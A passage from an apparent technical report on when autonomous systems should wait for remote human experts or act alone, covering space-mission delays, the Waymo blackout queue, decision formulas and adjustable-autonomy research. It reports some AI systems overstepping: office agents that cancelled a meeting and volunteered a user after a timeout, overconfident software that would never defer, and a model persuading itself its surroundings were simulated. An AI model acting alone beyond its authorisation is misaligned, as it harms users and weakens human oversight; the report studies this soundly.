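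The longer delay affected effort more than output. Crews completed on average only about one activity fewer, but with the old tools, the crew's average workload rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale where anything above 3 calls for improvement. Astronauts started new tasks while they waited for answers about old ones, and then had to remember where they had stopped. One wrote details down in case the ground team asked for them again minutes later.

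With the new tools, the crew's workload no longer rose with the delay. One astronaut finished the recommended procedure before ground controllers confirmed it was the right one. The controllers' workload still rose with the delay, partly because they had more screens and messages to follow.

Practice may explain some of the improvement, since every crew used the old tools first and faced the same combination of delay and scenario twice. But practice does not obviously explain why the tools helped the crew most at the longer delay. For novel anomalies, a more important limit is that the diagnostic software relied on a model of the electrical system and the ways it could fail. The software could replace help from the ground for foreseen faults, but the crew would still have needed an expert for a fault missing from the model.

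Frank and colleagues believe their experiment underestimates the harm from delay. The habitat's systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's, so participants usually had attention to spare and could finish their tasks by trying harder. During a dangerous fault on a complex vehicle, a crew would have less attention to spare, and the delay might cause unfinished work instead of tiredness.

Of the 15 studies that Karasinski and colleagues summarise, only the one by Kintz and colleagues (2016) took place on a real spacecraft. ISS astronauts did some tasks with a 50-second one-way delay and others with no delay. They reported significantly lower well-being and poorer communication on the delayed tasks, along with stress and frustration. These self-ratings do not show whether the delay would have led to a wrong repair.

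### Gaps in the experiments

Few experiments have used the delays that crews will face. For their 2024 review, Parisi and colleagues gathered 117 papers and kept 22 that reported experiments on two parties working together. These contained 32 results, of which 28 concerned delays between 30 seconds and 22 minutes one way. Only the air traffic study used delays within the lunar range.

Four of the 22 papers studied problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, all at five minutes one way. None did so at the maximum of 22 minutes, where a crew would most need to solve problems by itself. Diamond and colleagues have since used a 20-minute delay, but they measured how the controllers coped rather than how a crew diagnosed a fault.

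The 2025 review by Karasinski and colleagues used a wider search and found 52 studies in 48 papers, but only two studies at lunar delays. It lists small samples and a lack of repeated experiments among the field's limitations. Few studies compared several delays directly, so it is hard to tell where performance starts to fall or whether it falls gradually. The review left out telemedicine and remote control of robots, which probably hold more evidence on short delays.

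People who work with these delays disagree about how much lunar delays matter. According to the same review, NASA's flight operations staff considered them a lower-priority concern, while some interviewees said people overestimate their ability to cope with delay. NASA's Artemis II crew has since flown around the Moon with such a delay. Michigan State University calls the flight a real-world test of teamwork but gives no measurements from it.

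A laboratory study that NASA planned in 2025 could replace some of the notional thresholds with measured ones. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of participants, one playing an astronaut and the other a flight controller, working together on routine and off-nominal tasks at delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds. The researchers want to find the delay at which performance, workload or teamwork clearly worsens. If performance falls sharply between two of these delays, designers will know roughly when to hand oversight to the crew. If it declines gradually, they will have to choose the point themselves, based on how much harm a late correction could do.

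## When many systems ask for help at once

A remote expert may answer late, even over a fast link, if many systems need help at once. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars could reach the company's remote assistants in about a quarter of a second, but some waited at junctions for minutes without a reply, and one stalled car held up an ambulance.

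### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

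The timeline combines the utility's account, as reported by Smart Cities Dive, with two filings to the state regulator: Waymo (2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
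| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

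Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo said its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Emergency workers moved two more by Waymo's count, and at least four by the city's, which was possible because the cars had steering wheels and pedals. SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that cars without human controls would need towing, which would make a similar failure much worse.

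The surge also affected the telephone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo. Dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. As a result, the people who knew which stopped cars were blocking an ambulance or fire engine couldn't tell the company.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and acknowledged that emergency workers should not have to clear its cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its managers said they had not cancelled trips immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. They would not say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. The summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis,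 but that figure counts stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. The city's records support him on the timing, since they show dispatchers calling Waymo's hotline about three hours before the suspension, although Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. His distinction between operations and software is less clear-cut, because the rule that made cars wait for confirmation, which had been reasonable for a small fleet, was part of the software.

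Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The company told the hearing that it had also trained more hotline staff and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

### Why normal staffing fails

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants do not watch particular cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that each request goes to a shared pool and that the average reply takes "a matter of seconds". Waymo plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day.

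Such planning works well when requests are independent. Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait. If *N* people are on duty and the requests would keep *B* of them busy on average, the chance is

*W* / (*W* + *S*), where *W* = (*B*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *B*)

and *S* is the sum of *B*^*i* / *i*! for every *i* from 0 to *N* − 1.

This example uses assumed request rates because no company discloses the real ones. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends a request once every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and keep 50 assistants busy on average. By the formula, about one request in 200 has to wait.

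An outage then makes 1,000 of the cars ask for help within five minutes. With the usual requests from the other 2,000, that makes 267 requests a minute. The queue grows by 127 a minute, so after five minutes about 630 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about 4.5 minutes.

If the rate then returns to normal, the queue takes another 16 minutes to clear. But in a blackout, cars reach another dark signal soon after getting an answer. If each of the 1,000 cars needs a new confirmation five minutes after its last answer, the response time settles at nearly seven minutes, and about 570 of them are stopped at any moment. Cars in other cities that share the same assistants wait just as long.

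The real backlog probably had further causes. Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had produced a request, and all had come between 5 and 11 p.m., they would have added only about 20 a minute, which the assistants in the example could absorb. The real requests must have taken longer to answer, come in short bursts, or gone to only some of the staff. The last explanation is plausible because Waymo sends each request only to assistants certified for that type. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent other kinds of request.

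Another possible cause is poor management of the queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that companies lack good systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would explain. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car first achieves nothing, because it still can't move.

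### How many vehicles one person can support

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can support vary widely, partly because they concern different kinds of help. Driving a vehicle remotely takes far more of a person's time than advising it. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to a passage quoted by Human Progress (2026), though they have since relaxed the rule. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks and found that a fleet with one operator for about every 2.2 trucks could complete more than 95 percent of its planned distance. The average wait for an operator was 10 to 15 minutes, which is tolerable for a parked truck but too long for a car in a junction.

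At the other extreme, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) reports an estimate that about 19,000 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that a vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. That rate comes from Waymo's 2018 tests in California and counts the times its cars stopped driving autonomously, not their requests for advice. At that rate, Waymo's whole fleet would keep less than one assistant busy, but the company has 70 on duty, so it presumably receives far more requests.

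Goodall then considers an emergency in which every vehicle in Boston needs a remote driver at once. On average, about 147,000 vehicles are on the road there, nearly eight times the number of operators estimated for the whole country. Staffing that seems ample for unrelated breakdowns nationwide would therefore be too small for such an emergency.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) mathematically analyzes requests that arrive in groups. It considers a system that simulates many situations a car may soon face and sends them all to remote staff at once, but the same reasoning applies when one event affects many cars. If separate incidents become twice as frequent, fewer than twice as many staff are needed, because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. Los Angeles, for instance, has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times the staff.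 If each group of requests doubles in size, however, the staff needed also doubles.

A company that plans only for the average number of requests per minute will therefore have too few people. In the example above, about 72 assistants would keep the chance of everyone being busy at 0.1 percent if the 100 requests a minute were independent. If they arrived in groups of 20, the company would need about 120 assistants, according to an approximation by Daw and colleagues. Even 120 may be too few in a blackout, because their method treats the requests within a group as separate tasks, whereas stopped cars block other cars and create new requests.

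### What each remedy costs

Triage, which means answering the most urgent requests first, needs no extra assistants. If 60 of the 630 waiting cars in the example were blocking a junction or an emergency route, assistants could answer those first in under half a minute, and the other cars would wait at most that much longer. But triage requires knowing which cars are urgent. A car can report that it is in a junction, but it may not detect an ambulance three streets away. Dispatchers know where the ambulance is going, so their calls and messages should help set the order. During the Chinatown fire, the city twice sent companies a message to avoid the area, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

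Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer their emergency hotlines within 30 seconds and to keep cars out of areas that emergency services close off, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Researchers are also working on software that ranks the cars. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses short data messages from each vehicle to identify those likely to need an operator and explain what each plans to do.

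Some requests can share one answer. If hundreds of cars request help with dark signals in the same district, one person can confirm the blackout and send that fact to every car, as Waymo's staff can now do. This saves the most time, but it also spreads any mistake to the whole fleet. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. The shared answer should cover only what is true across the district, such as the loss of power. Each car still has to check for a police officer, a fire hose or a pedestrian.

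A company could instead keep more people in reserve. Keeping up with 267 requests a minute would take 134 assistants, but on a normal day only 50 would be busy. The reserve also has to start work within minutes, because the queue in the example passes 600 in the first five minutes. Waymo says it can deploy extra assistants when needed, but it could not tell the hearing how many people it had added for surges. A cheaper reserve would be staff who normally do work that can wait, such as checking whether a car is clean, if they are also certified to answer urgent requests.

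Withdrawing the fleet early, as Koopman recommends, reduces the number of requests before the queue grows. But it also strands passengers and loses income, often for an outage that would have ended within the hour. Withdrawal can also come too late to help much. Reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, when many cars still had to finish trips or cross dark junctions on their way to a depot. Often, the cars should instead park at the nearest safe place and leave in small groups. A fixed trigger could keep the decision to withdraw from depending on a utility's optimistic forecast. If Waymo's managers had to begin withdrawing cars whenever more than 100 requests were waiting, they would start within a minute in the example. Companies still seem to act after the trouble starts. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck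 on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Finally, when the queue is long, cars could stop asking questions that they usually get right. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car may request help even when it can confidently proceed, and that cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant answers. In the earlier ask-or-act example, if a long wait in a junction raised the penalty for asking from 5 to 20, the confidence a car needs to act without asking would fall from 95 to 80 percent. But people would then catch fewer errors. At one mistake per thousand, 7,000 crossings of dark junctions would include seven wrong decisions. A car's record on ordinary days may also overstate how well it will do in a blackout, when other traffic behaves differently.

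### Fleets of software agents

Software agents can create the same kind of queue faster. Suppose 2,000 copies of an agent use one payment service, and an expired security certificate makes the service reject them. All 2,000 could ask for help within seconds. If five engineers work separately and spend 15 minutes on each request, they will need 100 hours to answer them all, although renewing the certificate once would solve every case.

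The engineers therefore need software that groups requests by their probable cause. The failing service, the error code and the time of the first failure are better clues than the wording of a request, because each agent may describe the same fault differently and add its own mistaken theory. One engineer can then investigate a few examples from the group while the others answer unrelated requests. An agent with a different and more urgent fault may end up in the large group, so the software should separate out any request that leaves little time before harm occurs or has readings that don't fit the rest.

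A company can often pause a whole fleet of software agents with little harm, but the pause must also stop automatic retries. If each of 2,000 agents retries a failed payment service every ten seconds, the service receives 12,000 useless calls a minute, which could slow the repair. If all the agents resume at once after the repair, they may overload the service again. Engineers could instead restart 100 agents a minute, which would take 20 minutes and let them stop if the first agents fail.

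## Calculating whether to wait or act

The earlier ask-or-act rule leaves out what may happen before the answer arrives. If a system can estimate how long an answer will take and how soon the fault will do damage, it can use both estimates to decide whether to wait or act.

### The longest wait worth accepting

Suppose a system has one chance to fix a fault. Its own remedy works with probability *p*, and a remedy based on the expert's advice works with probability *q*. The advice arrives after a response time *R*. Until someone acts, harm occurs at a constant rate *h*, so a fault that has done no damage for an hour is as likely to cause damage in the next minute as it was in the first.

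The chance that the system is still undamaged when the advice arrives is e^(−*hR*). Acting at once succeeds with probability *p*, so waiting is better when

*q* × e^(−*hR*) > *p*, which is the same as *R* < ln(*q*/*p*) / *h*.

If *q* = 0.95, *p* = 0.6 and harm strikes after 60 minutes on average, the longest wait worth accepting is about 28 minutes. If the advice takes 10 minutes, waiting succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for acting at once. If it takes 40 minutes, waiting succeeds only 49 percent of the time.

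The limit is less than half the average time to harm because harm often strikes early. In this example, 37 percent of such faults do their damage within the first 28 minutes. The limit also depends heavily on how good the system's own remedy is:

| Chance that the system's own remedy works | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 30% | 69 minutes |
| 60% | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 3 minutes |

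Not every fault has a constant rate of harm. In *Time-Critical Action*, first published in 1997, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) distinguish situations that get steadily worse from those with a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until a particular moment. New Horizons was close to the second kind because its flyby commands had to start at a known time. If harm in the example were certain to occur at exactly 60 minutes, and the system's own remedy took five minutes, the system could safely wait until minute 55. The 40-minute wait would then succeed 95 percent of the time. The average time to harm is the same as with a constant rate, so a designer also needs to know how the risk changes over time.

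Horvitz and Seiver add that the system may be unable to determine when the fault began. This doesn't matter if the rate of harm is constant, but if the danger accelerates, a system that has only just detected the fault may have much less time than it estimates.

### When nobody knows how long the answer will take

Often the system cannot predict *R*. It can still decide from moment to moment, if it can estimate the rate *a* at which answers arrive. In any short interval, an answer may come, which raises the chance of success by *q* − *p*. Or harm may strike, which destroys a chance worth *p*. The system should keep waiting while

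*a* × (*q* − *p*) > *h* × *p*.

With the same numbers as before, waiting is the better choice if answers take less than 35 minutes on average. This limit is longer than the 28 minutes for a fixed wait because an answer that arrives at a random time sometimes comes early.

If both rates stay constant, this rule never produces a deadline. A system that was right to start waiting is in the same position an hour later, so it should keep waiting. Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, reached a similar result for callers on hold who cannot see the queue. If the rate of answers is constant or rising, a rational caller hangs up immediately or never. Real callers often hang up after a while, so the researchers added a small chance that the phone system had lost the call. The longer a caller waits without an answer, the more likely it is that the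 call was lost, so the expected rate of answers falls.

The same reasoning gives an autonomous system a deadline. Suppose 10 percent of requests get lost and the rest are answered after 10 minutes on average. Waiting is justified only while the chance of an answer in the next minute is at least 2.9 percent.

| Minutes without an answer | Chance that the request is not lost | Chance of an answer in the next minute (approximate) |
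|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 30 | 31% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 14% | 1.4% |

The system should therefore stop waiting after about 31 minutes and apply its own remedy as the fallback. With this deadline it succeeds 76 percent of the time. It would succeed 73 percent of the time if it waited forever and 68 percent if it stopped waiting after five minutes. If 30 percent of requests got lost, the best deadline would be about 18 minutes.

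A deadline also makes sense if the danger grows. Suppose no requests get lost and answers take 20 minutes on average, but the rate of harm doubles every 30 minutes, as it might in overheating equipment. Then the system should act after about 24 minutes.

The moment-to-moment rule fails when no answer can come at first. A crew near Mars may have to wait 40 minutes for any reply. During that wait *a* is zero, so under the rule they would give up immediately. They need to compare the whole wait with acting at once, as in the first formula. Mandelbaum and Shimkin's analysis has the same exception. When the rate of answers first rises and then falls, only the later crossing can be a good time to give up.

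### Good answers may be the slow ones

Both formulas assume that early and late answers are equally useful. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested a case where they were not. The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If its answer took longer than 2.1 seconds, the software rejected the sample as a fallback.

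When the model reasoned before answering, its late answers would have improved on the fallback of rejecting the sample by about five times as much as its on-time answers did. This is partly because an answer that agrees with the fallback adds nothing, and the answers that would have changed the outcome tended to need more reasoning. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of all answers therefore predicted about twice the benefit that the model delivered.

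The adviser in this experiment was a model that worked in seconds, so the factor of five is weak evidence about human experts. The researchers also found no clear deadline effect with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without much reasoning. But human experts probably also answer easy questions first, which are the ones a system is most likely to get right without help. A designer who sets a deadline from past records should therefore work out how each whole case would have ended under that deadline, because separate averages for speed and quality can make a short deadline look better than it is.

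Whether an answer arrives in time also depends on the number of other requests. When Barazandeh and colleagues ran a smaller model on a single processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of its reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79 to 1 percent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes such crowding in its ask-or-act rule by counting the delay each question causes for later ones as a disadvantage of asking, and the system cannot ask when the queue is full.

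### Holding costs, partial remedies and better diagnosis

The first formula also leaves out any loss from holding. If each minute of holding causes a loss equal to half a percent of the value of a successful repair, the longest acceptable wait in the first example falls from 28 minutes to about 20.

A partial remedy can allow a longer wait. If switching off some equipment doubles the average time to harm, the acceptable wait also doubles, from 28 to 55 minutes. The remedy may have a drawback, such as turning off a sensor the expert needs. But even if that lowered *q* from 0.95 to 0.85, the acceptable wait would still be 42 minutes.

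If the system can undo its own remedy, it can send the question, try the remedy at once and use the expert's advice if the remedy fails. With a 40-minute response time, this succeeds 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for acting alone and 49 percent for waiting. The 78 percent figure is based on the assumptions that the attempt is quick and harmless, that the system can tell whether it worked, and that the expert could solve every case the system can. These are strong assumptions for a novel anomaly, where a system may not know what its remedy will disturb.

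An agent can also continue work that does not depend on the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that having such work can make it better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent is busy. In one of their examples, adding a single unit of other work raised from 50 to 75 percent the chance that the best policy used the person's answer. An agent that asks only when it has nothing left to do would lose this benefit.

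The system can also use the wait to improve its own diagnosis. This alone justifies a delay only if *p* grows proportionally faster than the chance of surviving shrinks. In the example, *p* has to rise by about one percentage point a minute at first. If tests raise *p* from 60 to 80 percent in 10 minutes, acting after the tests succeeds 68 percent of the time. If the tests take 20 minutes, it succeeds 57 percent of the time, which is worse than the 60 percent for acting at once.

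A better diagnosis also makes the expert less necessary. At *p* = 0.8, waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if answers take less than about 11 minutes on average, rather than 35. A system should therefore recalculate its deadline after each informative test.

Delay can also raise the confidence a system needs before it acts. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), first published in 1991, makes this point about remedies that lose value over time. Suppose a remedy is worth 1 if the diagnosis is right and does 0.5 of damage if it is wrong. It is worth trying at any confidence above 33 percent. If delay halves the benefit but not the damage, the required confidence rises to 50 percent. So even if the diagnosis becomes more certain during the wait, it may fall further short of the confidence needed to justify the remedy.

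### When the system's estimates are wrong

A system that overestimates *p* will not wait long enough. Suppose its true chance of success is 60 percent but it estimates 85 percent. It calculates a maximum wait of 7 minutes, so if advice would take 10 minutes, it acts at once and succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 80. A system that underestimates *p* will wait too long. If it estimates the same 60 percent chance at 40 percent, it will wait up to 52 minutes. When the advice takes 40 minutes, it succeeds 49 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it had acted at once.

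The formula fails when a system is extremely overconfident. The diagnostic program described earlier, which covered only two faults, misdiagnosed a third with 99.9 percent confidence. If it used that figure for *p*, its estimated chance of success would exceed the expert's 95 percent, the calculated limit would be negative, and it would never wait for anyone. The calculation would then seem to justify acting alone on an unfamiliar fault, the kind of case that most needs an expert.

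Errors in *h* also matter. A system that overestimates the time it has by a factor of two will accept waits twice as long as it should. Designers cannot count on this overconfidence about safety to cancel out overconfidence about the remedy, which shortens the wait.

One precaution is to calculate with ranges. If *p* is anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, and the average time to harm is anywhere from 30 minutes to two hours, the limit could be anywhere from 5 to 104 minutes. A three-minute wait is clearly worthwhile and a three-hour wait clearly is not, but the formula gives no definite answer for waits between 5 and 104 minutes. Ranges this wide are probably normal for a novel anomaly.

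Designers can also cap *p* for any fault that no procedure covers. With a cap of 70 percent, the system in the example would accept a wait of up to 18 minutes, however sure it was. The cap should stay in place during the wait, because confidence can grow without new evidence, as seems to have happened when Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its surroundings were simulated.

### Adjustable autonomy

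NASA's Mission Control used calculations like these in the 1990s. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, first published in 1995, describe Vista, a program that helped engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, the engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or even the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. An expert estimated how the chance of destroying an engine grew with delay. Vista used estimates of this kind to rank the possible actions, so the method works only for faults that an expert already understands.

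Vista advised people who were already watching, but a system working alone also has to decide when to give up control and when to take it back. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy. The best-known study is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002). It grew out of Electric Elves, a set of software office assistants at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a program called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

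The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without news. The team then had Friday act by itself after five minutes without an answer. One copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. A third, following a rule it had learned, delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

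The same five-minute limit applied to every decision, though response times and stakes varied. Users answered in about five minutes at their desks and in about an hour on a handheld device, and they took around two days to decide whether to give a talk. Wrongly cancelling an important meeting was much worse than wrongly delaying a small one.

The researchers replaced the limit with planned sequences of handing over a decision and taking it back, which they called transfer-of-control strategies. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for an action that gains time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, so HDHA means that the agent asks, postpones, asks again and finally decides alone. The software calculated each action's expected value from what might follow, including the possibility that the user never replied.

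No sequence was best in every situation. In the researchers' model of a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking but eventually deciding alone scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no higher than deciding alone. Scerri and colleagues also proved that an agent should never take back a decision it has handed over if the rate of answers is constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate. In their office the harm did accelerate, as more people sat waiting for longer. Buying time helped most when a reply was moderately likely to come soon.

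Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that, after the change, it never repeated its earlier serious mistakes and that its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This evidence is weaker than that from a controlled trial, because the researchers were among the users and everyone knew how the assistants worked. An office system can also estimate response times from many similar decisions, which a system facing a novel anomaly does not have.

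The researchers also tested how sensitive the plans were to wrong estimates. Small errors had little effect on the agent's behaviour near the settings used in the office, but at other settings small changes altered it sharply. A designer who moves such a planner to a new job therefore has to test it again there.

### Time limits that people set in advance

A fixed rule, such as "wait 15 minutes, then take the fallback action", needs no estimate of *p* or *h*. People can test it beforehand and predict what the system will do. An overconfident system cannot override the rule if separate software enforces it.

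The rule does worse because it ignores how quickly the particular fault causes harm. If harm occurs after five minutes on average, it will have occurred in 95 percent of cases by the time a 15-minute limit runs out. If harm takes a day on average, the system in the first example should be willing to wait 11 hours, but a 15-minute limit would make it act long before an expert had looked at the problem.

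When cases are alike, a fixed rule may work almost as well as a full planner. Electric Elves also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, at first using the full planner. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. In a test on the records of three auctions, the code closed them at nearly the same times as the planner. It worked because the meetings and the pattern of bids varied little.

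Novel anomalies vary so much that a system has reason to calculate how long to wait for an expert, but they are also the faults for which its estimates are worst. A sensible compromise would be to sort faults by whether they leave minutes, hours or days to act, and to set a time limit and a fallback action for each group. The system could shorten the wait if it measures signs of danger, such as a rising temperature, but it should not do so because it is confident in its own remedy, since that confidence is the estimate most likely to be wrong.

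People can also limit a planner without replacing it. Users of Electric Elves could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to leave certain decisions to them. The software then looked for the best sequence of actions within those limits. Even when the researchers combined every user's restrictions, the planner had many choices left.

### Later work on drones and AI agents

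*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied the idea to many drones and a few humans. When a decision might need human input, a small program carried it around the group and either got an answer or made the decision itself.

*AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system for coordinating AI agents that keeps a question open when the waiting period runs out, rather than treating the missing result as if it had arrived. The system can refer the question to the supervisor of the agent that asked, who can seek clarification, give the work to another agent or remove the need for an answer. Before a wait begins, the system also checks that the agent being asked is not already waiting for the agent asking, since neither would then ever reply.

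Asking someone else avoids a poor fallback action but starts a second wait. If the rate of harm is constant, the time already spent does not affect the comparison, so the system in the first example should wait up to another 28 minutes for a second expert who is as good as the first. If the danger is growing, the second limit must be shorter. The first expert may also answer after the system has acted. By then the advice may no longer apply, so the software should pass it on as information instead of acting on it automatically.

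*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using transfer-of-control methods to decide when today's AI agents should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. It notes that the models would have to account for uncertain tool results, permissions, whether an action is reversible and whether a human is available. Most of these can enter the formulas as probabilities or rates, but permission cannot. An agent that is forbidden to delete a database is still forbidden to when the answer is late, however high its *p*. Its fallback action must be one that people authorised before the wait began.

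## What accident and mission records show about waiting

The formulas for waiting require estimates of how soon help will come and how soon the fault will do harm, but crews in real emergencies have often had neither. Accident reports and mission records show what some of them asked for, what they got back and how much time they actually had.

### United 232: engineers with no answer

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart between Denver and Chicago. The damage drained all three hydraulic systems, which moved the flight controls, so the pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the two wing engines. They asked the airline's maintenance centre in San Francisco for help. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990).

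| Minutes after the failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Crew messages the airline's dispatch office, asking for a call |
| 11 | Crew first speaks to maintenance, which can suggest nothing new |
| 13 | A DC-10 training pilot travelling as a passenger reaches the cockpit |
| 17 | Maintenance says it is contacting flight operations |
| 29 | Maintenance says engineers are gathering and listening |
| 33 | Crew sends its last message to maintenance |
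| 38 | Dispatcher asks about landing at Lincoln, Nebraska, instead of Sioux City, and gets no reply |
| 44 | Aircraft hits the runway at Sioux City and breaks up |

The crash killed 111 of the 296 people on board, and another passenger died a month later. The radio link had almost no delay, but the engineers did not begin to gather until 24 minutes after the crew's first message. When the captain asked whether anyone had reached maintenance, the flight engineer answered, "he's not telling me anything."

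A faster meeting would probably not have helped. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulics too unlikely to need a procedure. After the crash, experienced pilots, including test pilots, flew the same failure in a simulator. They could control speed, direction or touchdown point, but hardly ever all three at once. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway, and that training would not have helped.

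The training pilot gave the help that mattered, working the two throttles by hand while the captain and first officer handled the other controls. The nose kept rising and falling in a cycle of about a minute, which nobody could have corrected by giving advice over a radio. The crew also never stopped to wait. They were already heading for Sioux City when they first spoke to maintenance, so the request took some of the flight engineer's attention but did not delay the landing.

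### Swissair 111: checklists and a hidden fire

In September 1998 the pilots of a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva noticed an odd smell and then some smoke. They blamed the air conditioning, but a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no detectors. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the first systems failed 13½ minutes after the pilots noticed the smell. The aircraft hit the sea seven minutes later, killing all 229 people on board.

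The remote helper in this case was an air traffic controller. Less than four minutes after the smell appeared, the captain made a "Pan Pan" call, which signals urgency but not an emergency, and proposed going back to Boston, about 300 nautical miles behind. Within a minute the controller suggested Halifax, 56 miles away.

The pilots then prepared for an orderly landing. At 30 miles they were still too high to land. The aircraft was heavy with fuel, so they decided to dump some, and about 11 minutes after the smell they agreed to turn away from the airport, towards the sea. Meanwhile, the captain worked through the smoke checklists. The first step in one was to cut power to the cabin, which stopped the ventilation fans. That would have reversed the airflow above the ceiling, sending air towards the cockpit. The autopilot failed 24 seconds later, and the pilots soon declared an emergency.

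The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* concludes from investigators' calculations that the crew could not have landed safely even if they had descended as fast as possible from the time of the Pan Pan call. It reaches the same conclusion for a diversion starting at any point after the first smell.

H. G. Bombardi, an airline captain, tested several diversions in a simulator and disputed this in AeroSafety World (2009). The investigators' time in the table comes from *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, a pilots' forum discussion that quotes their calculation. The other times are the actual clock times plus Bombardi's flying times.

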